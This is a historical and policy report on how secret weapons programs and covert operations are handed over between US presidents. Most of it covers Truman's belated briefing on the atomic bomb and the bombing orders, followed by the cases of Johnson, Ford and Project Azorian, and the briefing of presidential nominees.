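# Handing over secret strategic weapons programs between US presidents, from the atomic bomb to a possible classified AGI project

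## What makes a weapons program secret, and when presidential power passes

Secret strategic programs are classified weapons and operations, including intelligence and sabotage, that are important enough for the US president to decide their course. When a new president takes office, they have to learn that each program exists, take command of it and decide whether to continue it. The presidency has changed hands fifteen times since the United States set out to build an atomic bomb. Several of the new presidents took over weapons or operations they knew little about, with orders and deadlines that other people had already set. Harry Truman was the first, and did not get a full briefing on the bomb until April 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

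Two sets of rules shape these handovers. Executive orders, statutes and department manuals determine who may know a secret, and the Constitution sets when power passes from one president to the next.

### Levels, need-to-know and compartments

The current classification system, set out in Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), has three levels based on the harm a leak could do. Disclosure of Confidential information could damage national security. The expected damage is "serious" for Secret information and "exceptionally grave" for Top Secret information. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that inspects how agencies handle secrets, confirms in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order was still in force in August 2026. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*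 (2025) describes a system that has run "largely unchanged for over seventy years", so the categories fit the older cases reasonably well, even where the vocabulary is newer.

A security clearance does not give its holder access to every file at that level. Under Obama's order, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which means that someone in the executive branch has decided the holder needs that particular information for an authorized government task. For example, an Air Force colonel with a Top Secret clearance who works on satellites is not entitled to see Top Secret files on submarines.

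Some secrets are grouped into compartments, each open only to people the government has individually approved for it, whatever their general clearance. Being "read in" to a compartment means being formally admitted and told what it contains. Before then, an official may not know the compartment exists.

### Special access programs

The formal version of this arrangement is the special access program, which limits access more strictly than its classification level requires. Under Obama's order, only the director of national intelligence, the attorney general, the secretaries of defense, state, homeland security and energy, or their principal deputies can create one, unless the president authorizes someone else. The official creating it must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules will not protect it, unless a statute requires the program. Each program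 must also be reviewed every year. The order does not require the president's signature, so a president can inherit a special access program that no earlier president personally approved.

The military's programs protect "advanced systems, capabilities, technologies, and operations", in the words of the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024). The department arranges them in tiers, with broad "umbrellas" at the top and compartments and sub-compartments beneath. They also differ in how far the government admits to them, and the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) gives the definitions:

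- An acknowledged program is one whose existence the government admits, while its technologies and techniques stay secret.
- An unacknowledged program is one whose very existence is secret from anyone without authorization. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of Timber Wind, a project of the late 1980s to develop a nuclear-powered rocket.
- A waived program is an unacknowledged program that the secretary of defense has exempted from the normal reports to Congress, and its access controls are tighter still.

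Under the Department of Defense instruction, a newcomer to a secret program needs a formal nomination from someone who already has access to it and can vouch for the newcomer's need to know and likely contribution. An incoming adviser who has never heard of a program can therefore hardly start this process alone. For people elsewhere in the executive branch, the deputy secretary of defense or the director of the department's central office for these programs then decides whether to grant access. Requests on behalf of the White House, the National Security Council and political appointees pass through two Pentagon offices.

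Some rules make it easier for new officials to get access. Each year the deputy secretary of defense approves a list of positions whose holders get access to all the department's programs, so some newcomers gain access with the job. The department has also cut some paperwork. Until September 2021, eight months into Joe Biden's presidency, even Senate-confirmed appointees and senior White House officials had to complete a five-question screening form, and any "yes" answer led to further inquiry. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Removes Screening Questionnaire on Special Access Program* (2021) attributes the change to a memorandum by Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary.

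A program's files can stay secret after the program closes. The Department of Defense can "archive" a program that it no longer uses but still considers too sensitive to release. Only a few program offices then keep access, though they may grant it to others. A new administration that wants to know what its predecessors tried and abandoned may have to go through those offices.

### Nuclear secrets and covert action

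Nuclear weapons have their own secrecy law. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that all atomic-energy information in the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was "born classified", meaning it was secret from the moment someone produced it, without any official having to decide. *Security Classification of Information* recounts that Congress kept the project's strict controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 but transferred the work from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act named the protected information Restricted Data. The law was sweeping for its time, given that Congress conceded in the Act that nobody could yet determine how civilian use of atomic energy would affect society.

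The 1954 Act that replaced it kept the term. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have since declassified or removed from the category. Because the definition covers all such information, a new bomb design falls under the Act as soon as it exists, whereas ordinary classification starts with an official's decision that a piece of information needs protection.

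A new president can rewrite the ordinary classification rules by issuing another executive order, but an order can't override the statute behind Restricted Data. Obama's order expressly gives that statute precedence.

Covert action is documented differently. It is secret activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Since 1974 Congress has required the president to approve such operations by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) through a "finding", a determination that the operation is important to national security. A 1991 law extended the requirement across the government and required findings to be in writing. In an emergency the written finding may come up to 48 hours after the president's decision, but it cannot authorize something that has already happened. The CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles in 1961 predated these laws and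 had no finding in the modern sense.

The law sets no expiry date for a presidential finding, so an operation approved by one president can continue under the next until the new president cancels or changes it. The new president can at least ask to see the finding. A weapon still in development may have no such document, only budget lines, contracts and a department head's decision to restrict access.

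This report includes intelligence and sabotage operations alongside weapons because they provide some of the best evidence on handovers. The government handles the two in much the same way. Obama's order puts weapons systems and covert action in a single list of subjects that officials may classify, and special access rules can cover both. Operations are also better documented, because their failure or exposure has often led to official inquiries, leaks and memoirs, while a weapon that was never used may have left little public record. The comparison is limited because someone usually has to approve or reject an operation by a certain date, while a weapons program can go on for years without a deadline for a decision.

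### What a president can know, and who has to speak first

A president needs no security clearance. The office carries authority over the clearance system, and the U.S. Code's chapter *Access to Classified Information* (2006) directs the president to set the access procedures that bind every executive department and agency. Bill Clinton did so in a 1995 executive order, also titled *Access to Classified Information*. The order regulates access by government employees and defines "employee" to exclude the president and vice president.

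A president's right to know everything is of limited use if the president does not know what to ask. Presidents depend on officials to tell them that a program exists, and those officials may be busy, assume that somebody else has done it, or decide it can wait. The written rules do not entirely solve this problem. Under Obama's order, an agency head must brief the national security advisor on any or all of the agency's special access programs "upon request". The advisor can ask for the whole list without naming a single program, but somebody has to think of asking and then trust that the list is complete.

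Unlike the president, new White House staff need clearances and admission to each compartment, so for days or weeks a president may know about a program and have no trusted aide to discuss it with.

Neither a candidate nor a president-elect, the winner of the election before inauguration, has the authority to give an officer orders or stop an operation. The ordinary rules on access to secrets also fit them poorly, because need-to-know refers to an authorized government task and they hold no new office yet. What they learn depends on the sitting government. Statutes dating from 1963 support the winner's preparations but grant no share in command.

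### From election day to 20 January

Election day is the Tuesday after the first Monday in November. The electors, who formally choose the president, vote in their states in mid-December, and Congress counts their votes on 6 January. Under the Twentieth Amendment, ratified in 1933, the old term ends and the new one begins at noon on 20 January. The transition, the period from election day to inauguration, therefore lasts 73 to 79 days, though a disputed count can take up weeks of it.

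The outgoing president keeps every power of the office until noon on Inauguration Day. Even a president who has just lost an election can still approve a weapons test, sign a finding or change the orders of military commanders. At noon, all of that authority passes to the successor at once, regardless of how much the successor has learned.

Not every change of president follows this calendar. When a president dies or resigns, the vice president takes over immediately.

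| Kind of change | Years since 1945 | Notice the successor had | Who was still in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or resignation | 1945, 1963, 1974 | None after a death; days at most before Richard Nixon's resignation | At first, the cabinet and most White House staff |
| Election, same party | 1989 | A full transition | Career officials, military officers and some political appointees |
| Election, change of party | 1953, 1961, 1969, 1977, 1981, 1993, 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021, 2025 | A transition, sometimes shortened by a dispute | Career officials and military officers, with few political appointees |

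A vice president who takes over mid-term has no time to prepare but inherits advisers who already know the secrets. Those advisers also made the earlier decisions and may be slow to reconsider them. After a change of party, the new president has had more than two months to prepare and brings in people with no stake in the old policy. Most of these people arrive without access to the compartments, and the officials who had access are leaving.

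Succession by election within a party falls somewhere in between, though 1989 is a poor guide to it because George H. W. Bush had been vice president for eight years and had earlier run the CIA. The change in 2025 was also unusual because Donald Trump was returning to office after four years away. He had some knowledge of the older programs but did not automatically know what had happened to them since he left.

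### Four tests of a handover

It is easy to treat a handover as a briefing, and to call it a success if the briefing took place. A briefing settles only one of the things a new president needs. The cases that follow call for four tests:

1. **Knowledge.** Does the successor know that the program exists and what it does?
2. **Independent advice.** Can the successor consult someone who understands the program and does not depend on it for a career or a reputation?
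3. **Working control.** Will the people running the program receive the successor's orders and carry them out?
4. **Freedom to change course.** Can the successor still stop or redirect the program at a bearable cost?

The Pentagon's procedures separate the first test from the third. In a step called "inclusion", military commands learn about a secret capability but gain no authority to use it. A separate, later decision grants that authority.

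An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a new president hears on the afternoon of 20 January about a plan to wreck the fuel pumps at a rival's naval base. The program's director gives a full and honest account, so the president passes the test of knowledge. But everyone in the room who understands the pumps works for the director, and the new national security advisor will not have access until the following week. The previous president also signed an order that lets a field commander launch further attacks without asking Washington. The new president cancels it, but the cancellation has to go through a liaison office whose chief left at noon, and it never reaches the commander. The first devices are already inside the pumps, on timers that no one can switch off.

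## Presidents who took over without a transition: Truman, Johnson and Ford

Vice President Harry Truman took over mid-term on 12 April 1945, as did Lyndon Johnson on 22 November 1963 and Gerald Ford on 9 August 1974. Truman's case had by far the greatest consequences, because the Manhattan Project was less than four months away from a usable weapon. The period from his oath to the end of the atomic bombing lasted 120 days.

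| Date in 1945 | Days since the oath | Step | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | 0 | Truman hears of a powerful new explosive | Secretary of War Henry Stimson, who chose to mention it |
| 25 April | 13 | First full briefing | Stimson, who asked for the meeting |
| 6 June | 55 | Truman receives advice to use the bomb without warning | A committee under Stimson |
| 16 July | 95 | Test explosion in New Mexico | General Leslie Groves, head of the project, and his scientists |
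| 25 July | 104 | Written order to bomb Japanese cities | Groves, who drafted it; Stimson and General George Marshall, who approved it |
| 6 August | 116 | Hiroshima | Air commanders in the Pacific, under the July order |
| 9 August | 119 | Nagasaki | The same commanders, under the same order |
| 10 August | 120 | Halt to further atomic bombing | Truman |

### What Truman knew before 12 April 1945

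Franklin Roosevelt shared the secret of the atomic bomb project with Vice President Henry Wallace, but not with Wallace's successor, Truman. *Atomic Fission Bombs* (Groves, 1945) records that Wallace, who held the office until January 1945, belonged to the small group that advised Roosevelt on atomic policy. Truman did not join that group when he became vice president, even though the secretary of state and a few leaders of Congress knew the project's general purpose by then.

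According to the Department of Energy's official account, *Harry S. Truman*, Truman did not know the Manhattan Project existed until Roosevelt died. It adds that he had come close to discovering it as a senator from Missouri, when he chaired a committee that investigated waste and corruption in war production. In June 1943 the committee began asking about land the government was acquiring near Pasco, Washington, for what became the Hanford plutonium works. Groves had Stimson telephone Truman to ask him to leave the site alone, and Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for what went on there. *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (History.com Editors, 2009) dates the call to 17 June.

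Truman's letters suggest that he learned a little more than the official account describes. In July 1943 he wrote to Lewis Schwellenbach, a former Senate colleague and by then a federal judge in Washington State, that he had heard the land was for a plant connected with a secret weapon and a terrific explosion. He tried again to investigate the project in March 1944, and Stimson again persuaded him to stop.

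Truman therefore knew in 1943 that the Army was building something at Hanford for a new weapon. There is no sign that he knew the weapon was atomic, how far the work extended beyond Hanford, or when the weapon would be ready, so it is fair to call him "unaware" of the project as a whole.

### Thirteen days to a full briefing

Stimson stayed behind after Truman's first cabinet meeting, on the evening of 12 April. In memoirs published ten years later, Truman recalled that Stimson told him about an immense project to develop an explosive of almost unbelievable power. Stimson gave no details, and Truman was left puzzled. The next day James Byrnes, who had run the war mobilization office under Roosevelt and soon became Truman's secretary of state, told Truman that the explosive might be able to destroy the whole world.

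Truman's first impressions of the program came from two advisers who already had firm opinions about it. Byrnes thought the bomb would let the United States dictate terms at the end of the war, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, while Stimson stressed that it could upset the international order and would require new ways of keeping the peace.

Nearly two weeks later, on 24 April, Stimson (1945), in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, asked for a talk "on a highly secret matter". He said he had mentioned it soon after Truman took the oath but had not pursued it because of the pressure the president was under. He now wrote, "I think you ought to know about it without much further delay." TIME's *Crossing the Moral Threshold* explains the wait less generously, saying that neither Stimson nor Groves was in a hurry because they knew that others had already made the important choices.

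Both explanations may be true. Either way, the delay meant that Truman lacked a proper account of the weapon when he confronted the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, over the future of Poland on 23 April, the day before Stimson sent the letter. Several of Truman's advisers expected the weapon to change relations with Moscow, and Stimson himself wrote that the matter had a strong bearing on foreign relations.

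### The two papers of 25 April

Truman met Stimson at the White House on 25 April for about 45 minutes. Burr (2005) recounts in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* that Groves came in by a back door to avoid reporters. Anders (1988), in *The President and the Atomic Bomb*, found that Stimson spent the first ten to fifteen minutes alone with Truman, discussing the postwar control of atomic energy. Groves then joined them, and Truman read one copy of Groves's paper while Stimson and Groves followed on another.

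Truman had half an hour to absorb Groves's 23-page paper, which started from the physics of fission. More than a decade later, Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." The historian Alex Wellerstein, who reproduces that recollection among the documents for his 2025 book *The Most Awful Responsibility*, doubts that anyone could have digested so much new and surprising material in that time.

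Groves described two designs. In the gun-type bomb, a small cannon would fire one piece of uranium into another to start the explosion. In the implosion bomb, a shell of conventional explosives would crush a ball of plutonium. His forecasts for the two can be checked against what followed:

| | Groves's forecast, 23 April | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gun-type bomb ready | About 1 August, with no full test | Dropped untested on Hiroshima, 6 August |
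| Its power, in tons of TNT | 8,000 to 20,000 | About 15,000 |
| Implosion test | Early July | 16 July |
| Implosion bomb ready for combat | Latter part of August | Dropped on Nagasaki, 9 August |
| Its power, in tons of TNT | 4,000 to 6,000 | About 21,000 |

The paper's estimates of timing were good, but its estimate of the implosion bomb's yield was far too low. Because that was the design the project could produce in quantity, Truman's briefing understated how much destruction would soon be possible. Groves did expect later weapons to reach the equivalent of perhaps 100,000 tons of TNT.

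The Manhattan Project had spent $1.493 billion by the end of March 1945, and Groves expected the total to reach $2.842 billion by June 1946 if the war went on. The uranium works in Tennessee alone employed about 32,000 construction workers and 47,000 operators. To Groves's relief, Truman showed no concern about the money.

Groves reported that Soviet diplomats and spies had been seeking information about the project since early 1943. Japan had no prospect of building a bomb in time for the war. American forces had just captured about 1,100 tons of uranium in Germany and destroyed a processing plant there, and he no longer saw any possibility of a German bomb. Fear of a German bomb had done much to start the American project, so a new president could have asked whether the plans should change now that the threat was gone. Groves did not raise that question. He wrote that the target "is and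 was always expected to be Japan", and the first part of a specially trained bomber group was about to leave for its overseas base.

Truman also inherited commitments to other governments that he had taken no part in making. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed at Quebec in 1943 that neither the United States nor Britain would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. The two governments had also secretly arranged with Belgium in September 1944 to buy uranium from the Belgian Congo and control the ore there for a further ten years.

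Stimson's own three-page paper, *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), dealt with what would come after the war. He told Truman that the United States would probably have the weapon within four months and that a single bomb could destroy a city. The United States could not expect to remain the only country with such a weapon. Cheaper methods of making it would probably appear, and then a small nation or even a group might build a bomb in secret and use it suddenly against a much stronger country. To control the weapon, nations would have to accept inspections and internal controls that nobody had ever contemplated. Stimson warned that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed," and he thought that whether to share the technology, and on what terms, would become a central question in American foreign policy.

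Stimson's memorandum contained far more for a president to decide than Groves's did. Its practical proposal was a committee to advise the government on what to do once secrecy ended. Neither man asked Truman in his paper to decide whether to use the bomb on Japan.

### The Interim Committee

A week later Stimson asked Truman to appoint the committee. Stimson named it the Interim Committee because he expected Congress to set up a permanent body after the war. He chaired it, and Byrnes sat on it as Truman's personal representative.

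The committee was the closest thing Truman had to a second opinion, but it was not very independent. Stimson and two other members, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had been on Roosevelt's atomic policy group since early in the project. Byrnes answered to Truman but already favored the bomb. The committee's technical advisers were four scientists from the project, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

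On 31 May the members agreed that the best target would be an important war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". They considered and rejected a harmless demonstration. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists their reasons: the bomb might fail, the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and the weapon would lose its power to shock. In the first week of June, Byrnes and Stimson brought Truman the committee's advice, which was also to attack as soon as possible and without warning. Truman agreed.

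Some officials and scientists argued for another course, but Truman heard little of it. On 29 May Marshall, the Army chief of staff, warned privately of the "opprobrium" that careless use could bring. In June a group of project scientists in Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Their report reached Stimson's office, but Oppenheimer's panel advised against the proposal. Leo Szilard, another Chicago physicist, then collected about 68 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Truman, who had left for Europe and never saw it.

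Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy and the only committee member to dissent, changed his mind in late June and called for a preliminary warning to Japan. Burr reports that the historian Gar Alperovitz has cited evidence that Bard discussed this with Truman, but that Bard later denied meeting the president and the White House appointment logs support his denial. Truman may therefore never have heard Bard's case in person.

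On 21 June the committee also recommended freeing the new president from the Quebec promise by revoking the clause that required British consent. The clause stayed in force, and Britain gave its consent in early July.

### Who approved the first test

The first atomic explosion, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July. It is hard to say which president approved it. In 1987 an Energy Department manager told a House committee that presidents had approved every American nuclear test, and that Roosevelt had approved Trinity. Someone pointed out that Roosevelt had died before the test. Anders, a historian at the department, searched Groves's office files to find out what had happened.

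Anders concluded that Roosevelt and Truman had both approved the test, though neither did so in a single clear document. In August 1944 Groves wrote in a progress report that it would "probably be desirable" to explode an implosion bomb before using one in combat. Roosevelt approved the report on 30 December, at a meeting that lasted little more than half an hour and dealt mainly with a dispute over secrets passed to France. Anders thinks it unlikely that they discussed the test. Truman read about the planned test in Groves's paper on 25 April 1945 and did not object, which Anders counts as implicit approval. Anders suspects that Truman asked about it in some detail, because the test was close and Truman's memoirs mention the scientists' uncertainty about the size of the explosion.

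The evidence for that last point is thin. There is better evidence that Roosevelt left Truman little record of the project. Roosevelt was formally head of the atomic policy group but never took part in its proceedings. Groves used a small staff and gave many instructions by word of mouth. He also took back the reports that went to Roosevelt, so his own office held the only set. Truman would have had to ask Groves what Roosevelt had agreed to.

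Truman was in Potsdam, outside Berlin, to meet Churchill and Joseph Stalin when the test took place. Five days later Stimson brought him the full report, *The Commanding General, Manhattan District Project (Groves) to the Secretary of War* (Groves, 1945), which estimated the explosion at 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT or more. Stimson noted that the report gave Truman "an entirely new feeling of confidence".

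### The bombing order and the halt

Senior Air Force commanders asked for the written order, apparently because they did not want to be responsible for the first atomic attack on a city without formal authority. Marshall, who was also in Potsdam, asked Washington for a draft on 22 July. Groves wrote it, Marshall and Stimson approved it, and General Thomas Handy, the acting chief of staff, signed it on 25 July.

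*Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (Handy, 1945) directed the bomber group to drop its first "special bomb" on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki when weather allowed after about 3 August. Further bombs would follow on the same cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff", so neither Nagasaki nor a third attack required another decision in Washington. The four-paragraph order cites the approval of the secretary of war and the chief of staff, and mentions the president only in a paragraph on who may release information.

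According to the Department of Energy, Truman approved this order. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had found no contemporary evidence that Truman even saw it. People sometimes mistake Truman's handwritten note from Potsdam, with the words "release when ready", for his authorization. He was answering a 30 July message from Stimson about the press statement that the White House would issue after the attack.

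Truman did intervene on one target, Kyoto, the former imperial capital and the planners' first choice. Stimson wanted it spared, partly because he feared that destroying it would turn the Japanese toward the Soviet Union after the war. He raised it with Truman again on 24 July, and Truman emphatically agreed. Groves still called Stimson's efforts "interference" nearly twenty years later. The episode shows that a president could enforce a decision about the targets, and that Truman made this one because a cabinet member brought it to him.

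The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August killed at least 70,000 people immediately. Three days later, clouds and other problems kept the second crew from bombing Kokura, so they bombed Nagasaki instead, immediately killing at least 39,000 more. Many others in both cities later died of injuries and radiation sickness.

In a memorandum on 10 August, Groves told Marshall that the next bomb would be ready for use about a week later, ahead of schedule. Marshall wrote at the bottom: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told the cabinet he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. According to Henry Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he did not like killing "all those kids".

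On 14 August, with no surrender yet, Truman told British visitors that he might have to order an atomic attack on Tokyo. Japan surrendered later that day. Unlike in July, using a third bomb would by then have required his explicit order, which had not been needed for Nagasaki.

### Did Truman decide, or only refrain from interfering?

Groves thought that Truman had decided very little. In his memoirs he described the president's role as "one of noninterference", meaning that Truman chose not to upset existing plans. In an interview around 1963 he said that writers unfamiliar with the project imagined a formal paper in which the president ordered a given place bombed after a given date, and that this was "not the way it was done". Several historians have reached similar conclusions. Burr cites Barton Bernstein, who finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb should be used,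 and Robert Norris, who calls the decision one "not to override previous plans".

Groves is a biased witness. His account makes him the central figure, and Wellerstein warns that his later recollections are self-justifying. Groves also tried to take credit for stopping the bombing, although his memorandum of 10 August shows that he was rushing to get the next weapon ready. However, the documents support his account of the bombing order.

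The opposing view is that Truman did decide to use the bomb. In a speech he drafted for a press dinner in December 1945, he called the bombing the most terrible decision anyone had ever had to make and wrote that "the President had to decide." The Department of Energy agrees that he made the decision, on the advice of Stimson and the committee. Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, another historian of the bomb, also argue that it was "a real decision", because Truman had to choose between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, urged him in June to promise that Japan could keep its emperor, and Truman expected the Soviet Union to enter the war against Japan. On this view, Truman made a decision by letting the bombing go ahead when he knew of these possibilities, whether or not he signed anything. The halt on 10 August supports this view because it showed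 that he could have stopped the operation earlier.

The National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) is closer to Groves's view. It argues that Truman claimed more responsibility than the record supports, because he had already gone along with Stimson, Groves and others on using the bomb as soon as it was available, and had a real say only on Kyoto.

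Wellerstein asks instead how well Truman understood the plans he was leaving alone. His main evidence is Truman's journal for 25 July, the date of the bombing order. Truman (1945) wrote that he had told Stimson to use the weapon on military objectives, and that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein takes this literally, though many historians have read it as self-deception or an effort to look good. He argues that Truman came away from the talks about Kyoto believing that he had chosen a military base over a city. As Ross (2026) summarizes the argument in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Stimson had exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima to save Kyoto, and Truman later called Hiroshima "a military base" in good faith.

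Wellerstein also believes that Nagasaki took Truman by surprise. The timetable Truman saw on 24 July put the first bomb "of tested type" at about 6 August and the next at about 24 August. It covered only the implosion design and left out the gun-type bomb, which needed no test, so a reader could easily conclude that there would be one attack and then a pause of more than two weeks. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's account makes a similar mistake, giving those dates for "the first bomb" and "the second".

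Some evidence counts against this reading. Stimson had told Truman in April that one bomb could destroy a city, and Groves's paper described both designs with separate schedules. In June the committee advised attacking a war plant among workers' homes. Truman had therefore been given most of the facts at some point. Wellerstein answers that receiving a fact is different from understanding it, and that historians have too often filled gaps in the record with what a president ought to have known. He acknowledges that his account involves interpretation.

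His explanation is plausible, though the journal entry could still be wishful thinking. The narrower claim about Truman's role is better supported. Truman accepted the committee's advice in June and nobody asked him to reconsider it, so the bombing went ahead on plans he had not made. By contrast, he met the Joint Chiefs on 18 June to review the plan to invade Kyushu, heard casualty estimates and discussed the likely effect of a Soviet attack. There is no record of an equivalent meeting on the atomic bomb.

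Truman passed the first of the four tests on 25 April, but only formally. Almost all his advice came from the people who had built the program. He had full legal control throughout and first used it on 10 August, to stop the bombing. Bernstein and Sherwin think the attack on Nagasaki could have been avoided if leaders in Washington had kept control of the bombs instead of delegating it to Groves. Robert Maddox, a historian who defends the bombings, replies that the second bomb was needed to keep Japanese hardliners from explaining away the first. Even if Maddox is right, nobody in Washington considered between the two attacks whether the second was needed.

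### A seat for the vice president

Congress created the National Security Council in 1947 to bring the president's main foreign and military advisers together. The original law left out the vice president. An amendment in August 1949 made the vice president a member, and Alben Barkley, Truman's vice president, was the first to serve.

This gave every later vice president a regular place in discussions of war and foreign policy, and access to many of the papers. Nixon, as vice president, chaired the council while Dwight Eisenhower recovered from a heart attack in 1955. But a seat on the council does not give access to any particular compartment, and it helps little if the president makes the important decisions elsewhere. What vice presidents learn still depends largely on the president. Jimmy Carter, for example, gave Walter Mondale the same daily intelligence report he received himself,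 and later presidents have generally done the same.

### Johnson in November 1963

Johnson had far more preparation than Truman. He had spent nearly three years on the National Security Council and attended many of the meetings that John F. Kennedy called during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But he did not attend the small meeting on 27 October at which Kennedy approved a private assurance to Moscow about removing American missiles from Turkey, and little evidence suggests that anyone told him about the assurance afterward. Kennedy's staff also kept him off the distribution list for the president's daily intelligence summary.

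Doctors pronounced Kennedy dead at 1 p.m. in Dallas, and Johnson took the oath aboard Air Force One at 2:38. The Army warrant officer who had been carrying the satchel of nuclear war plans for Kennedy flew back to Washington with the new president. Within hours, Johnson had taken over nuclear command, including the standing instructions, known as predelegation, that allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency without asking him. CIA director John McCone showed him the intelligence summary the next morning.

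When Johnson took office, the military had a procedure for transferring nuclear command to a new president at any hour, but no comparable procedure required the CIA to list its secret operations for him. On the day Kennedy died, a CIA officer in Paris offered a Cuban official a pen rigged with a poison needle to use against Fidel Castro. Johnson seems to have learned about the agency's assassination plots only in 1967, after a newspaper column prompted him to ask for a report.

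### Ford and Project Azorian in August 1974

Ford had been vice president for eight months when Nixon resigned, and a CIA officer had been bringing him the daily intelligence report since earlier that summer. He inherited a secret CIA operation, Project Azorian, whose ship was already at sea. In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles had sunk in the Pacific, in water about three miles deep. The CIA had built a huge ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, to raise the submarine, and hid its purpose with a cover story about deep-sea mining for the billionaire Howard Hughes.

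Nixon approved the mission in June 1974, on condition that the recovery not begin until he was back from a summit in Moscow. The ship reached the wreck on 4 July. When Ford took the oath on 9 August, the lift was in its last stage and much of the submarine had broken away and fallen back to the seabed. Senior advisers briefed him within days. Ford had the knowledge that Truman had lacked, but he had very little time to give an order that could have changed the outcome, and abandoning the lift might itself have drawn Soviet attention.

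Ford's real choice was whether to try again to recover the lost section. The CIA began preparing a second attempt for the summer of 1975, but the press exposed the project early that year and the Soviets stationed a ship over the site. In June, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger advised Ford that Moscow would not let another mission proceed undisturbed, and the administration dropped it.

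## Briefing candidates and presidents-elect since 1952

Most new presidents since Truman have had a transition period to prepare, and intelligence briefings have been their main source of secret information during it. Truman started the briefings in the summer of 1952. He was not running for another term, and he told CIA director Walter Bedell Smith to brief both nominees, remarking, "There were so many things I did not know when I became President."

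John Helgerson, a senior CIA analyst who led the team that briefed Bill Clinton in 1992, later wrote the agency's history of these briefings, *Getting to Know the President* (Helgerson, 2012). He describes two aims, to inform the next president about the world and to help the CIA build a close working relationship with them. Neither has much to do with American weapons, although Truman's ignorance of the atomic bomb was the most dramatic example of what Truman hoped the briefings would prevent. The briefers are intelligence officers who talk mainly about foreign countries.

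### Truman's offer to Eisenhower

In August 1952 Truman invited the nominees, Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson, to lunch with his cabinet and offered them weekly CIA reports. Eisenhower, the Republican, refused the lunch, saying he should receive only what all Americans could know. But he accepted the reports on condition that they did not limit his freedom to discuss foreign policy. Truman wrote back by hand that Eisenhower had let "a bunch of screwballs" come between them.

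A CIA officer briefed Eisenhower four times before the election, twice aboard his campaign train. Eisenhower usually spent 15 to 20 minutes reading, mostly short items on the situation in 20 or more countries, then talked for another 10 or 15. At the last session he complained that he "missed the G-3 information", meaning American military plans and operations, and said nobody could fully understand Korea or the Soviet Union without it.

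After the election Smith took over the briefings himself. Eisenhower was about to visit Korea and did not want to rely on the Army's account of the war, so he asked Smith for the CIA's own assessment. Smith's staff still had to get their military facts from the Army and Navy. The Atomic Energy Commission told Eisenhower about the hydrogen bomb separately.

### What nominees hear

The procedure is now more formal. The fourth edition of Helgerson's *Getting to Know the President* describes how it worked in 2016. In June, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, sent proposed ground rules to Denis McDonough, Obama's chief of staff, who approved them within a week. By custom, the chief of staff offers the nominees briefings after the party conventions, and the director's office then arranges the sessions and proposes subjects.

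Ted Gistaro, the career analyst in charge, chose eight subjects, including Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and terrorism. Obama asked him to add counterintelligence. Donald Trump had two sessions, totaling four hours, and brought two advisers. Hillary Clinton had one session and came alone. If either nominee asked about a subject not on the list, the briefers had to tell the other and offer the same briefing.

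The rules excluded intelligence operations and policy from these sessions, so a nominee could learn what the government knew about North Korea's missiles but not what it might secretly be doing to stop them.

Nominees do not need a security clearance to be briefed. In 2016 Paul Ryan, the Speaker of the House, asked Clapper to withhold the briefings from Clinton because of how she had handled classified emails, and some of Trump's opponents wanted him excluded too. Clapper refused Ryan's request, replying that nominees receive the briefings "by virtue of their status as candidates". Minor-party candidates are not always invited. The CIA briefed George Wallace in 1968 and John Anderson in 1980, but the Obama administration did not offer briefings to the Libertarian or Green nominees in 2016.

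Briefers have sometimes gone beyond foreign developments. In 2008, Mike McConnell, then the director of national intelligence, briefed Obama as a nominee for ninety minutes in a secure FBI conference room (VPM, 2009). According to Woodward's *Obama's Wars*, McConnell talked about American drone strikes in Pakistan, a covert program that was still classified, though newspapers had widely reported it.

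### Did Kennedy know about Cuba before the 1960 election?

The practice of not telling nominees about operations developed after a quarrel between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon. In March 1960, Eisenhower had approved secret planning against Fidel Castro's government. In August, Nixon, the vice president and Republican nominee, asked CIA director Allen Dulles whether Kennedy was hearing about it. Dulles replied, in effect, that he was telling Kennedy a little but not too much. Nixon said, "Don't tell him anything. That could be dangerous."

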